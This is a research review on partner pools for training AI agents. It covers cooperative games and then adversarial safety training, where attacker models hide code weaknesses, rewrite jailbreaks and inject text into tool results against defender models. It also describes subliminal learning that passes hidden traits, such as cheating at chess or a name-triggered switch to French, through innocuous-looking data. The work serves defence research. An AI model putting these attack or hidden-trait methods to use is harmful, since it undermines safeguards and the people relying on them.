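Each method trained ten agents. Each agent then played with 15 partners from every pool, nearly all of them new to it. The table shows its average score with partners made the same way as its training partners and its average score with partners from the other three pools.

| Training method | Same kind of partner | Other kinds of partner | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
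| Human-like limits | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 (+23.1 to +125.3) |
| PBT | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 (−58.3 to −15.8) |
| FCP | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 (−70.7 to −28.9) |
| Joint training | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 (−51.1 to +5.5) |

PBT and FCP both scored clearly lower with partners made in a different way, even though the partners in the first column were also new to them. But the pools differ in difficulty, and every method scored lowest with the partners that had human-like limits. Those partners count as "other kinds" for PBT and FCP but as the "same kind" for the agents trained with such partners, which exaggerates both the losses of PBT and FCP and the gain of the other agents.

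PBT scored about 193 with the limited partners and FCP about 183. Excluding that pool from the published averages raises PBT's average with other kinds of partner to about 268 and FCP's to about 258, which reduces their losses to roughly 10 and 22 points. Most of PBT's loss and about half of FCP's therefore came from one difficult pool. The remaining losses could still reflect overfitting, but these smaller figures have no confidence intervals, and the other pools may differ in difficulty too.

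Simmons and colleagues also compared the methods on partners from pools that neither had trained with. The agents trained with human-like limits scored about the same as PBT (4.5 points lower) and FCP (4.0 points higher), and the intervals for both differences include zero. Their training made them less dependent on one kind of partner but did not make them better overall.

It is also uncertain how closely the limited partners resemble people. A pilot with 20 people playing alone compared playing styles on a combined measure of 22 features. The limited partners were at a distance of 4.12 from human play and unrestricted agents were at 7.41, while two random halves of the human group were only 1.19 apart. Simmons and colleagues plan to pair all four kinds of agent with 100 people, which would test whether rankings from artificial partners predict rankings with human ones.

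## Choosing a pool of training partners for language models

The small networks that play Hanabi badly with unfamiliar partners learn the game from scratch, so each pair has to invent its own conventions. Language models start from human text, much of it shared across models. If that text gives them common conventions, they may work well with unfamiliar partners without training with a pool. Safety training still needs a pool, but for a different purpose, which may call for different partners.

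### Whether language models fail with unfamiliar teammates

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models play Hanabi in teams of two to five. Most teams consisted of copies of one model, but in one experiment one Grok-3-mini agent played with one to four o4-mini agents. Teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points out of 25, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. By contrast, SAD's self-play agents lost nearly all their points when they played with partners they had not trained with.

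This result covers only one pairing, and Ramesh and colleagues call it preliminary. A team that scores 11 to 15 points probably makes little use of subtle conventions, so its score would fall less with a partner that doesn't share them. The scoring was also lenient, because a team that lost all its lives kept its points.

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They gave coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code, the rules of a game and two hours to write a program that could play it with an unknown partner. An agent received scores only from games its program played with itself. Each model did this six times, with differently worded prompts, and the six programs then played with one another. The table shows cross-play scores in Overcooked V2, a version of Overcooked designed to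 test coordination with strangers. The earlier methods in the table include other-play and FCP.

| Kitchen | Best of four earlier methods | Lowest of four coding agents | Highest of four coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 112 | 174 | 197 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 62 | 162 | 211 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 46 | 129 | 137 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 6 | 130 | 150 |
| Test-Time, simple | 6 | 155 | 172 |
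| Test-Time, wide | 23 | 120 | 218 |

Programs written by different models also worked together, beating the best earlier cross-play score in every Overcooked V2 kitchen in the table and in every tested version of Yokai, a cooperative card game. Programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the best pairing. Weaker models wrote programs with lower cross-play scores, so the result may not extend to the small open models used in most safety experiments.

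In Hanabi, the best specialised networks still score higher than the coding agents when they play with each other. One method averages 24.4 points in cross-play between its own training runs, compared with 18.7 to 19.5 for the coding agents. But the same networks average 4.4 points with a bot that follows conventions used by human players. Claude Fable 5.1's programs average 14.9 with that bot, and 20.3 if the coding agent first reads a description of the conventions. Networks from separate training runs of the same method can evidently learn shared habits that other partners don't have.

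Language models still fail in a much simpler game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees one of the two animals and Bob has to guess which. Alice can set a light to on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, and either player can stop early for a small reward. The light works well if the players have agreed on what it means, and "on means cat" is as good a convention as "on means dog". Strangers have no such agreement, so guessing from the light earns them 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5.

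Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that pairs of different models scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for cat, which worked when its partner was also Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 read "on" as dog, calling this the natural convention in its written reasoning. The much smaller Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think chose the safe option. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was a copy of itself. As Alice, it then removed the wall about 5% of the time instead of about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

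The two studies have authors in common and conflict less than their titles suggest. Chirra and colleagues used newer models and let them test and revise their programs, which seems essential for consistently high scores. Overcooked also gives a program time to watch its partner and adjust, whereas Cat and Dog ends after one signal. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, so a newer model alone is not enough. With a short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the models consistently chose the safe option.

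### How shared text supplies conventions

Shared text helps when it suggests a single answer. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, players must match the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2. Programs written by different models nearly always matched A with 1 and C with 2, as a person probably would. Networks trained from scratch have no access to this order and learn to choose a safe option with a lower reward.

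In Cat and Dog, the text can suggest either that "on" means cat or that "off" does. "Cat" comes before "dog" in the alphabet, and models often list "on" before "off", which suggests that "on" means cat. But "off" and "on" also stand for 0 and 1, which puts "off" first and suggests that "off" means cat. For a model that reads the rules in German, the alphabetical order is reversed, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

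Copies of one model have even more in common. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) describes a game that rewards two players for choosing the same option. If two copies both choose option A, one earns 3 points and the other 2. If both players randomised according to the game's mixed equilibrium, they would average 1.2 points each. This tendency to choose alike could hurt copies in games where players must take different roles.

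The coding agents probably didn't succeed by remembering the particular games. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens, yet its programs outscored every earlier method in the table. The coding agents' programs also worked together in two kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed for the study.

Shared habits make it easier for language models to work with unfamiliar partners, but they also mean that several of a pool's models may attack in much the same way even if they have different names.

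### How attackers differ from teammates

Training favours predictable behaviour in teammates, because a teammate scores higher when its partner interprets its signals correctly. An attacker is instead rewarded when the defender misreads its messages, so it learns to remove signs of the attack. A defender that recognises its training attackers by their style is therefore relying on a cue that a new attacker may not show.

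The training goal changes as well. Write J(π, p) for the score of agent π with partner p, F(π, p) for its failure rate, and P for the pool:

Cooperation: choose π to maximise the average of J(π, p) over P

Safety: choose π to minimise the maximum of F(π, p) over P

A defender's average failure rate can hide a weakness to one attacker. Suppose, hypothetically, that one defender fails 2% of the time against each of nine attackers and 40% against a tenth, while another fails 8% of the time against each of the ten. The first has the lower average, (9 × 2 + 40)/10 = 5.8%, but anyone who can choose the attacker will choose the tenth, against which the second defender fails only a fifth as often. Even the highest failure rate measured may be too low, because the worst attacker may not be in the pool. Averages still matter for harmless partners, which a deployed agent will meet far more often than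 attackers.

Safety training may also lack the symmetry of coordination games, in which partners must settle on one of several equally good conventions. Two cooks have to choose the same pot, but an agent should refuse to leak a password whatever conventions the other agent follows. Defences that depend on a teammate are an exception. In WaltzRL, one model advises another on how to revise its replies, and a pair trained together could develop private conventions, as Hanabi players do.

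Most of the ideas from cooperative games survive these differences in some form:

| Idea | Use against attackers |
|---|---|
| Relabelling the game (other-play) | Limited, though shuffling agents' names could stop a defender from trusting a particular name |
| Old and half-trained checkpoints (FCP) | Useful, because they keep earlier attacks in training |
| Rewards for differing from other partners (TrajeDi, MEP) | Useful if only working attacks count, because nonsense is diverse too |
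| More practice with difficult partners (MEP) | Useful, because it moves training towards the worst case |
| A new environment in every episode (CEC) | Useful, with tasks and tools in place of kitchens |
| Partners written as programs (PopGen) | Useful as a starting point, but a fixed program does not learn from the defender's changes |
| A specialist for each kind of partner | Risky, because an attacker can imitate a harmless partner and get the more lenient specialist |

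A trainer can adjust MEP's sampling rule for safety by raising β, the exponent on each partner's difficulty rank. With four partners, the hardest one appears in 40% of episodes when β = 1 and about 72% when β = 4. A large β approximates the worst-case goal, but it leaves little practice with the other partners, so the defender may forget how to resist them.

### Peer-Relative Policy Optimization

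Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, train a pool on each side at once. Their method, Peer-Relative Policy Optimization (PRPO), uses four attackers and four defenders. All eight are adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to the same frozen model. In the main experiment that model is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the attackers hide known kinds of security weakness in changes to a program, and the defenders review the changes. One round goes as follows:

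1. The training program picks a piece of software, a development task, a kind of weakness and a label, "vulnerable" or "clean". About 30% of scenarios are clean.
2. Two of the four attackers each write a change that completes the task. A vulnerable change must also contain the weakness, and a clean one must not.
3. An isolated container builds the software, runs its tests and tries an exploit prepared in advance. A change earns nothing unless the software works and the exploit's result matches the label.
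4. All four defenders, frozen at this point, review the change and state how confident they are in each label. The attacker's reward is 1 minus their average confidence in the correct one.
5. The program updates each attacker according to how its reward compares with the other attacker's reward in the same scenario.
6. Two defenders review a stored change, and the program updates them by the same kind of comparison. This step needs no new test of the software.

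Every 50 rounds, the program also replaces the weakest adapter on each side with a slightly altered copy of a strong one or a blend of two survivors. It selects the weakest based on both recent results and how much each adapter's behaviour differs from that of its peers.

Running the code makes the reward hard to fake. In a sample of 600 changes, a static analyser, which inspects code without running it, wrongly flagged 18.3% of those that no exploit could trigger. A reward based on the analyser would have rewarded attackers for harmless code that looked dangerous. Attackers also get a higher reward when defenders wrongly flag a clean change, so they produce harmless examples that are hard to judge.

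The comparison in step 5 gives attacker i the advantage

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − average reward of the other attackers in the same scenario

In an example from the paper, the defenders' average confidence is 0.68 for one attacker's change and 0.32 for the other's. The rewards are 0.32 and 0.68, so the advantages are −0.36 and +0.36. An easy scenario would raise both rewards and leave the difference unchanged. If rewards have variance σ² and the two attackers' rewards have correlation ρ, then

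Var(R₁ − R₂) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Pahwa and colleagues measured a correlation ρ of 0.60, which predicts a variance of 0.8σ². They measured a variance of 0.77σ², so the comparison makes the training signal somewhat less noisy. If ρ were below 0.5, the comparison would make the signal noisier.

The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the share of vulnerable changes that a defender catches and the share of clean changes that it passes. Guessing gives 50%. Training used one TypeScript application, and the four unseen applications use Go, PHP and Elixir.

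| Defender | Training application | Unseen applications |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| Supervised training only | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| Frozen attacker | – | 60.8% |
| Single attacker and defender | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Four separately trained defenders, majority vote | 83.2% | 62.2% |
| PRPO without same-scenario comparison | 85.4% | 62.5% |
| Full PRPO | 87.0% | 64.8% |

All the defenders below the second row started from the supervised version. Training against a frozen attacker raised that version's score on unseen applications by 1.5 points, while full PRPO raised it by 5.5. The larger pool explains only part of PRPO's lead over a single pair. Four adapters per side without the same-scenario comparison scored 1.1 points higher than the single pair, and the comparison added another 2.3. Much of the pool's benefit therefore came from making the rewards more informative.

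PRPO gained 13.0 points over supervised training on the application it trained on, and less than half of that gain carried over to other applications. The test mainly covers transfer to new software and programming languages and provides little information about new attackers. Training on six more applications, with five more kinds of weakness, raised the score on unseen applications from 64.8% to 67.6%. This gain is almost as large as the one from replacing a single pair with full PRPO, so varied environments may help as much as extra partners, as in Overcooked.

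Pahwa and colleagues also trained without replacement and the preference for unusual adapters, which keep the adapters different from one another. Accuracy on unseen applications fell by 1.2 points to 63.6%. The correlation between peers' rewards rose from 0.60 to 0.86, and the attackers' variety fell from 5.4 to 3.2 on a scale with six dimensions. Five of 12 training runs collapsed, compared with one of 12 for the full method. How the new adapter is made matters much less, since plain copies of a strong adapter gave 64.5%.

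The same method works against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests. Here the defender is a guard that screens prompts for another model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the attackers rewrite harmful requests. The training rewards come from a classifier because there is no code to run.

| Guard | Attack success rate on WildGuardTest |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| WildGuard | 8.9% |
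| Single attacker and defender | 8.2% |
| PRPO without same-scenario comparison | 5.9% |
| Full PRPO | 4.6% |

Roughly half of the test's prompts are harmless, which lowers all these rates. On the harmful prompts alone, the rate fell from 72.0% to 9.2%. Refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest rose from 2.1% without a guard to 3.8%, so general caution explains little of the gain. The judge was separate from the classifier that supplied the training rewards, and a second independent judge gave a similar result (37.1% to 5.3%). However, the attacks were partly familiar, because the guard's supervised training used data from the same collection as WildGuardTest.

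A further test replayed the attackers' prompts. The final attackers succeeded 9.3% of the time against the final guard, 18.6% against a guard trained with a frozen attacker and 27.8% against WildGuard, which was not part of the training. Attackers from a quarter and half of the way through training succeeded 5.1% and 6.4% of the time against the final guard, so later training had not removed its resistance to them. All of these attackers came from the guard's own training run, so the results do not show how well it would resist an attacker built on another model.

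### Population training against prompt injection

A pool is well suited to training against prompt injection, because hostile text in a web page or email can come from anyone. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker and a defender that both start from Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker inserts text into the defender's tool results, and can change its approach within the same task after seeing how the defender responded. Each side trains against the current version of its opponent and a pool of frozen earlier versions.

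Training against old versions of opponents helped a little. Without them, the defender finished the user's task and the attack failed in 51.7% of tasks under attack. The figure was 52.2% or 52.7% when only one of the two roles trained against old opponents, depending on the role, and 54.1% when both did. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences could be partly chance.

A final stage had a much larger effect. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two models from other families, performed tasks while attackers saved from co-training tried to mislead them. The defender then learned to imitate the runs in which the task succeeded and the attack failed. The next table gives attack success rates in two tests. The attacker shares the defender's base model in the main test and is GPT-5.4 in AgentLAB, an outside benchmark.

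| Defender | Main test | AgentLAB |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.3% | 37.4% |
| After co-training | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| After imitation | 0.2% | 14.1% |

Imitation almost eliminated successful attacks in the main test but hardly changed GPT-5.4's success rate as an attacker. A defender that has overfitted to one family of attackers would likely show this pattern, but the two tests use different tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of the attacker. The final stage helped against some other outside attacks. On the harder version of InjecAgent, a benchmark of fixed injections, the attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 2.0%.

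In the final stage, when the same two teachers gave their demonstrations under fixed attacks instead of saved attackers, the attack success rate on the main test rose from 0.25% to 9.0%. CoER mixes model families among its teachers but not among its attackers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attackers built on other models could find weaknesses that this training misses.

*AgentSafeEvo* has an even narrower pool. Its attacker and defender are both Qwen3-8B, and its judge is a larger Qwen model. The attacker first learned from adversarial examples written by Gemini 3 Flash, but the reinforcement learning that followed used only Qwen models.

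OpenAI instead varied the defenders. Its attacker, GPT-Red, trains alongside "a collection of diverse defender LLMs" (OpenAI, quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). Practising on many defenders should make the attacker less dependent on any one defender's weaknesses. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* reports that GPT-5.6 resists much harder attacks than those it was trained on. However, the "diverse" defenders may not come from different model families, and a production model trained mostly on GPT-Red's attacks could still overfit to GPT-Red.

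### Choices in building a pool

PRPO's results support using more than one partner, but Pahwa and colleagues did not test pools larger than four per side, and four may be too few. If a share q of possible attackers uses a certain tactic, a pool of n attackers drawn independently will lack it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 10%, that is 66% with four attackers and 12% with twenty. Partners that start from the same weights are far from independent, so a pool of them is probably more likely to lack the tactic. It therefore makes sense to add partners that behave differently before adding more of the same kind.

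PRPO's adapters can learn different tactics, but they count as one family because they share a base model and its pretraining. Models from other families would probably add more variety. Ramesh and colleagues found that models given identical prompts used different strategies in Hanabi. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives, while Grok-3-mini consistently avoided losing any. Varying the prompts is easier and can also add variety, since o4-mini changed its strategy when it received a more detailed prompt.

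None of the experiments above shows how much a second family of attackers would help. A direct test would train one defender with four attackers built on its own base model and another with four attackers from different families. Both defenders would need to face the same number of attacks from attackers of similar strength, because otherwise a gain from stronger attackers could be mistaken for a gain from new families.

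Old checkpoints are easy to keep, and they protect against forgetting, as DACE's replay pool of old attacks does. But they add no new model family, and many of their attacks stop working as the defender improves. Yang and colleagues note that each update to CODEL's defender makes part of the attack population ineffective. A pool therefore needs new attackers as well as old ones. PRPO's replacement rule keeps its pool current, but a trainer might save the discarded attackers, because an attacker that fails now may succeed against a later defender.

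Training with FCP's partially trained cooking agents made the final agent much better at working with unfamiliar partners. Weak attackers can be useful for a similar reason. DACE's defender, for example, resisted its own strong attacker better than it resisted an untrained attacker. But a defender that already resists every weak attack learns little from more of them, so weak attacks should take up a small share of training. The pool also needs harmless partners with unusual requests, or the defender may learn to refuse anything unfamiliar.

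Sharing one base model takes much less memory than running several. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 GB, so eight separate models would need 112 GB for their weights alone. PRPO keeps one copy of the base model, and each adapter adds only about 0.1% to the number of parameters. One training run took about 32 GPU-hours for code review and 24 for jailbreaks, not counting the supervised training beforehand. In code review, most of the time was spent building and testing software, so PRPO reuses each tested change for several defenders.

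Attackers from other model families don't have to be trained during the run. A trainer could train the defender mostly against adapters on its own base model and bring in a frozen model from another family at intervals. Each frozen model needs memory only while it is in use, and none for training. Unlike a stored collection of its attacks, it can still react to the defender's replies within a conversation.

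## Training messages written by the same model family

Most of the attackers described so far share a base model with their defender. Self-play requires this, and in other setups it saves memory. A single strong model can also generate the attacks, as Gemini 3 Flash did for the first stage of AgentSafeEvo. In both cases, the defender trains on messages from one model family and may do worse on messages from another.

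There are several possible reasons, and each would call for a different remedy. The defender may identify attacks by the writer's style, or the writer may overlook the tactics that the defender is least prepared for. Text can also carry hidden traits that mainly related models pick up.

### Answers and messages

Some researchers prefer to train a model on text it wrote itself. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen copy of a model harmful prompts with an instruction to refuse them, and kept the answers that a safety classifier labeled safe. They then trained the model on these answers and on its own answers to harmless prompts. Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, and its average score on four reasoning tests rose from 74.5% to 77.2%.

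Lee and colleagues explain the advantage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Let p be the model's original distribution over answers to a prompt, α the probability that an answer passes the filter, and p⁺ the model's distribution over passing answers only. For any set of training answers r that all pass,

KL(r‖p) = −ln α + KL(r‖p⁺)

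If a quarter of the model's answers pass, the first term is 1.39 regardless of who writes the training data. The second term is zero only if the training answers follow the model's own distribution, so training on another writer's answers usually moves the model further from its original behaviour. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) found that, in models that process images as well as text, training on answers from outside teachers reduced attack success but increased over-refusal and moved the models' weights and outputs away from the originals.

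Lee and colleagues also swapped data between two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Their safety score averages three rates of harmful answers and one of over-refusal, so lower is better. The DeepSeek model's score fell by 14.3 points with Qwen's data, compared with 8.0 points with its own data in the main experiment. Safety training can therefore work well with another model's text. However, Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points in reasoning with the DeepSeek model's data, compared with 0.5 with its own. DeepSeek made its small model by fine-tuning a Qwen model, so the swap is weak evidence about unrelated families.

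These results concern answers, which the model learns to write, whereas the defender only reads its partner's messages. Reinforcement learning changes the probability of the defender's replies, and fine-tuning usually leaves the prompt out of the loss, so another family's messages would not teach the defender to write like that family. For most methods, the argument for self-written answers therefore does not extend to attacks. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is an exception because its loss covers every token, including the prompts.

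### Style as a sign of danger

Suppose model A writes every attack in training and people write every harmless message. A defender that refuses anything in A's style will earn the full reward without learning what makes a request harmful. It will then comply with attacks from model B and refuse harmless messages from A.

Models' styles differ enough for this to happen. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) trained T5, a small language model, to recognise which model wrote each text in a multi-agent system for political analysis. Gemini's text was the hardest to recognise, but T5 reached an F1 score of 0.945 (1 is perfect) on held-out examples. Claude scored 0.70 without training for the task, while Llama-3.3-70B scored about 0.24, close to the chance level of 0.20.

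Findings on whether models recognise their own text are less consistent. *Style, Not Self* (2026) reviews an early test in which GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and a later one that found no consistent ability across ten models. In a third test it reviews, Llama-3-8B-Instruct largely lost the ability once the texts had similar lengths. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models did little better than chance at naming the author of a text. Some had high accuracy on the simpler question of whether a text was their own, but only because they nearly always answered "no".

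A model can contain information about who wrote a text that it does not use when asked. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activations could separate the model's own summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were only one or two sentences long. Safety training could teach a model to use this information if authorship predicted which messages were attacks. However, the experiment compared a model with people, and telling two models apart may be harder.

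*Antares-Smaug* (2026) gives more direct evidence that defences can depend on the surface form of an attack. It fine-tuned models on one kind of manipulated text at a time and measured how much the success of other kinds fell. After training on one kind of injected sentence, the success of that kind fell by 22.1 points, of a second kind by 17.9 and of new injected sentences by 30.0. The success of attacks using unusual Unicode characters fell by only 2.2 points, and of attacks placed in descriptions by 0.5. The models had learned to resist a sentence that named an answer option, whatever its exact wording, but little else. The experiment varied the form of the attack but not the model that wrote it.

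Classifiers that screen prompts can also do much worse on new ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Nemotron-Safety-8B's accuracy fell from 64.8% on public prompts to 24.1% on unpublished ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 points. The likely cause is overfitting to public benchmarks, and the result gives no evidence that one writer's style was responsible.

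Trainers can keep a defender from relying on style cues by having every writer produce both harmful and harmless messages, as Self-RedTeam's attacker already does. To test a trained defender, they could have several models phrase the same harmless requests. If the defender refuses the training writer's versions much more often than the others, that would suggest it has learned to associate that writer's style with harm.

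### Shared blind spots

Balancing the messages does not help if the model writing them never produces the tactics that would fool the defender. Models trained on similar text may have similar gaps, so an attacker from the defender's own family could fail to generate an attack that the defender would also fail to recognise.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choices.

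On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement rate by 6.6 points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer raised it by only 2.2 points, and accuracy had a larger effect. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on errors 13.5 points more often than two average models. Capable models from different companies may therefore share many of their mistakes.

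Other tests also found that models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

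Correlation limits what a second writer can add. Suppose that each of two writers produces 70% of the tactics that work against a defender. If their gaps are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the tactics. With a correlation of ρ between the gaps, the share that both miss is

0.09 + 0.21ρ

At ρ = 0.8 this is 25.8%, only slightly below the 30% that one writer misses alone. The true correlation for attack tactics is unknown and may be lower than for exam questions or forecasts. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) studied attacks by one agent on another and found that the attacks carried over to some model families but failed badly against others.

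An attacker that learns can overcome a blind spot it shares with the target model, because any successful attack is rewarded. But it first has to produce one by chance.

A judge from the same family can make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues scored models' answers against a judge model's answers instead of the correct ones. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. In safety training, a judge from the defender's family might reward a harmful reply because it misses the same danger the defender missed. A judge from another family would probably help, but less than it could, because models from different families also share some errors.

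### Subliminal learning

The third possibility is that text carries traits unrelated to its meaning. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, use the same basic procedure:

1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
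3. A filter removes any output that is not a plain list of numbers.
4. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the system prompt, trains to reproduce the lists.
5. The student is more likely than before to name the cat as its favourite animal.

Blank and colleagues argue that the system prompt shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, called a steering vector. The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student that learns to write those numbers acquires a similar shift. Unrelated models represent concepts differently, so the same numbers should have little effect on them.

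Later experiments transferred more serious traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat in a computer chess task and had it write number sequences. Students trained on its token probabilities for those sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, a teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for prompts with male names.

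Results are mixed on whether the effect crosses model families. Blank and colleagues tested this indirectly, without training students across families. They found that a steering vector from one OLMo model helped predict text from that model and a related one, but made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. Dubiński and colleagues trained students across families and found no transfer. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found a little transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, report transfer between models that differ in initial weights, training data, size and architecture.

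| Experiment | What the student learned from | Same base model | Different base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues, letter counting | Answers to unrelated instructions | Accuracy rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% | 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control |
| Feng and colleagues, love of cats | One million number sequences | 57% to 80% of answers named cats | A few per cent |
| Tang and colleagues, animal preferences | Number sequences | 97% of Pythia runs beat every control, with a median gain of 35.3 points | 14% of runs between Pythia and OLMo did, with a median gain of 2.5 points |
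| Tang and colleagues, love of bears | The teacher's token probabilities | Transfer | Transfer in 26 of 30 pairs |

The student in the last row received much more information than the others, which may explain why its result seems to conflict with theirs. It wrote its own text, and at every position the teacher supplied the probability of each possible next token. The student could therefore learn how likely the teacher was to write "bear" even if the word never appeared. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the probabilities in a related test, almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Many of the 30 pairs also match models from the same family, such as Pythia models of different sizes. For ordinary text, the results fairly consistently show weak or no transfer between unrelated models.

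Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes subliminal learning stronger but isn't necessary for it. LoRA restricts each weight update to a small number of directions, called its rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues reproduced this pattern and traced it to the use of one learning rate for every rank. When they used a suitable rate for each, the lowest ranks showed the most transfer. When they trained all the weights, students expressed a preference for cats in only 3% of answers with 25,800 examples, but transfer was strong with 500,000.

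Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on tokens that appear in both training and testing, such as the system prompt, and usually fades if these change. Feng and colleagues' experiments do not contradict this finding, because they used the same system prompt throughout.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found a strong effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker one in Gemma-3-4B and almost none in Ministral-8B. The teacher and student always shared a base model. They tested only one rank and one learning rate, and Feng and colleagues' results suggest that other settings might still reveal the effect in Ministral.

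### What this means for safety data

In all these experiments, the student learns to imitate the teacher's outputs. Subliminal learning therefore gives little reason to expect a defender to acquire an attacker's traits if it only reads the attacker's messages and isn't trained to imitate them. However, nobody appears to have tested this for reinforcement learning.

The risk is greater when a defender learns from demonstrations. Dubiński and colleagues' chess result suggests that a trainer should not have a defender imitate text from an attacker with the same base model, even if the text looks harmless. Demonstrations from another family should pass on fewer hidden traits, though their ordinary meaning can still influence the defender. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 examples of a dataset meant to contain no trace of its teacher's preference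 for Catholicism. After stricter filtering, students named Catholicism about half as often. Such cues could affect models from any family, because they work through the words' ordinary meaning.

Subliminal learning is also a poor explanation for why a defender does well with one family's messages and badly with another's. A trait the defender acquired in training should show up with both partners, unless it depends on a particular prompt or format. Style and blind spots are more likely causes of the gap.

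### An experiment with crossed writers

Researchers could test these explanations by training copies of one base model from family A as defenders, each on one of three sets of messages. Family A writes the first set and family B writes the second. For the third, B rewords A's messages without changing the requests or tactics. Every set contains the same mix of harmful and harmless tasks. The researchers then test each defender on new messages from A, B and family C, which wrote none of the training messages.

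| Result | Trained on A | Trained on B | Trained on A, reworded by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer matters little | Similar failure rates on A, B and C | Similar failure rates on A, B and C | Similar failure rates on A, B and C |
| Style matters | Fails more on B and C | Fails more on A and C | Resembles the defender trained on B |
| Tactics matter | Fails on tactics that A rarely writes | Fails on tactics that B rarely writes | Resembles the defender trained on A |

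If shared blind spots are the problem, training on messages from B should also help the family-A defender more than training on messages from A does, especially when C writes the test messages. If every defender often fails on messages from C, two families of writers are not enough. A result between the last two rows would suggest that style and tactics both matter.

Family B might simply write stronger attacks, so the failure rates need a correction. Let F(x, y) be the failure rate of a defender trained on x and tested on y. The useful quantity is

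D = [F(A, B) − F(A, A)] − [F(B, B) − F(B, A)]

In an invented example, the defender trained on A fails 4% of the time on A and 14% on B, while the one trained on B fails 9% of the time on A and 6% on B. Subtracting each defender's failure rate on A from its rate on B gives 10 and −3, so D is 10 − (−3) = 13 points. If B's attacks instead succeeded 5 points more often than A's against both defenders, both differences would be 5 and D would be zero. With 500 independent test messages for each of the four rates, the standard error of the 13-point D is about 2.4 points, not counting variation between training runs.

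Rewording could weaken an attack or make it easier to recognise. As a control, A should reword its own messages too, and people should check a sample for changes in meaning. Repeating the experiment with a defender from family B would show whether a result depends on the writer and defender sharing a family or only on the quality of the writer's messages.

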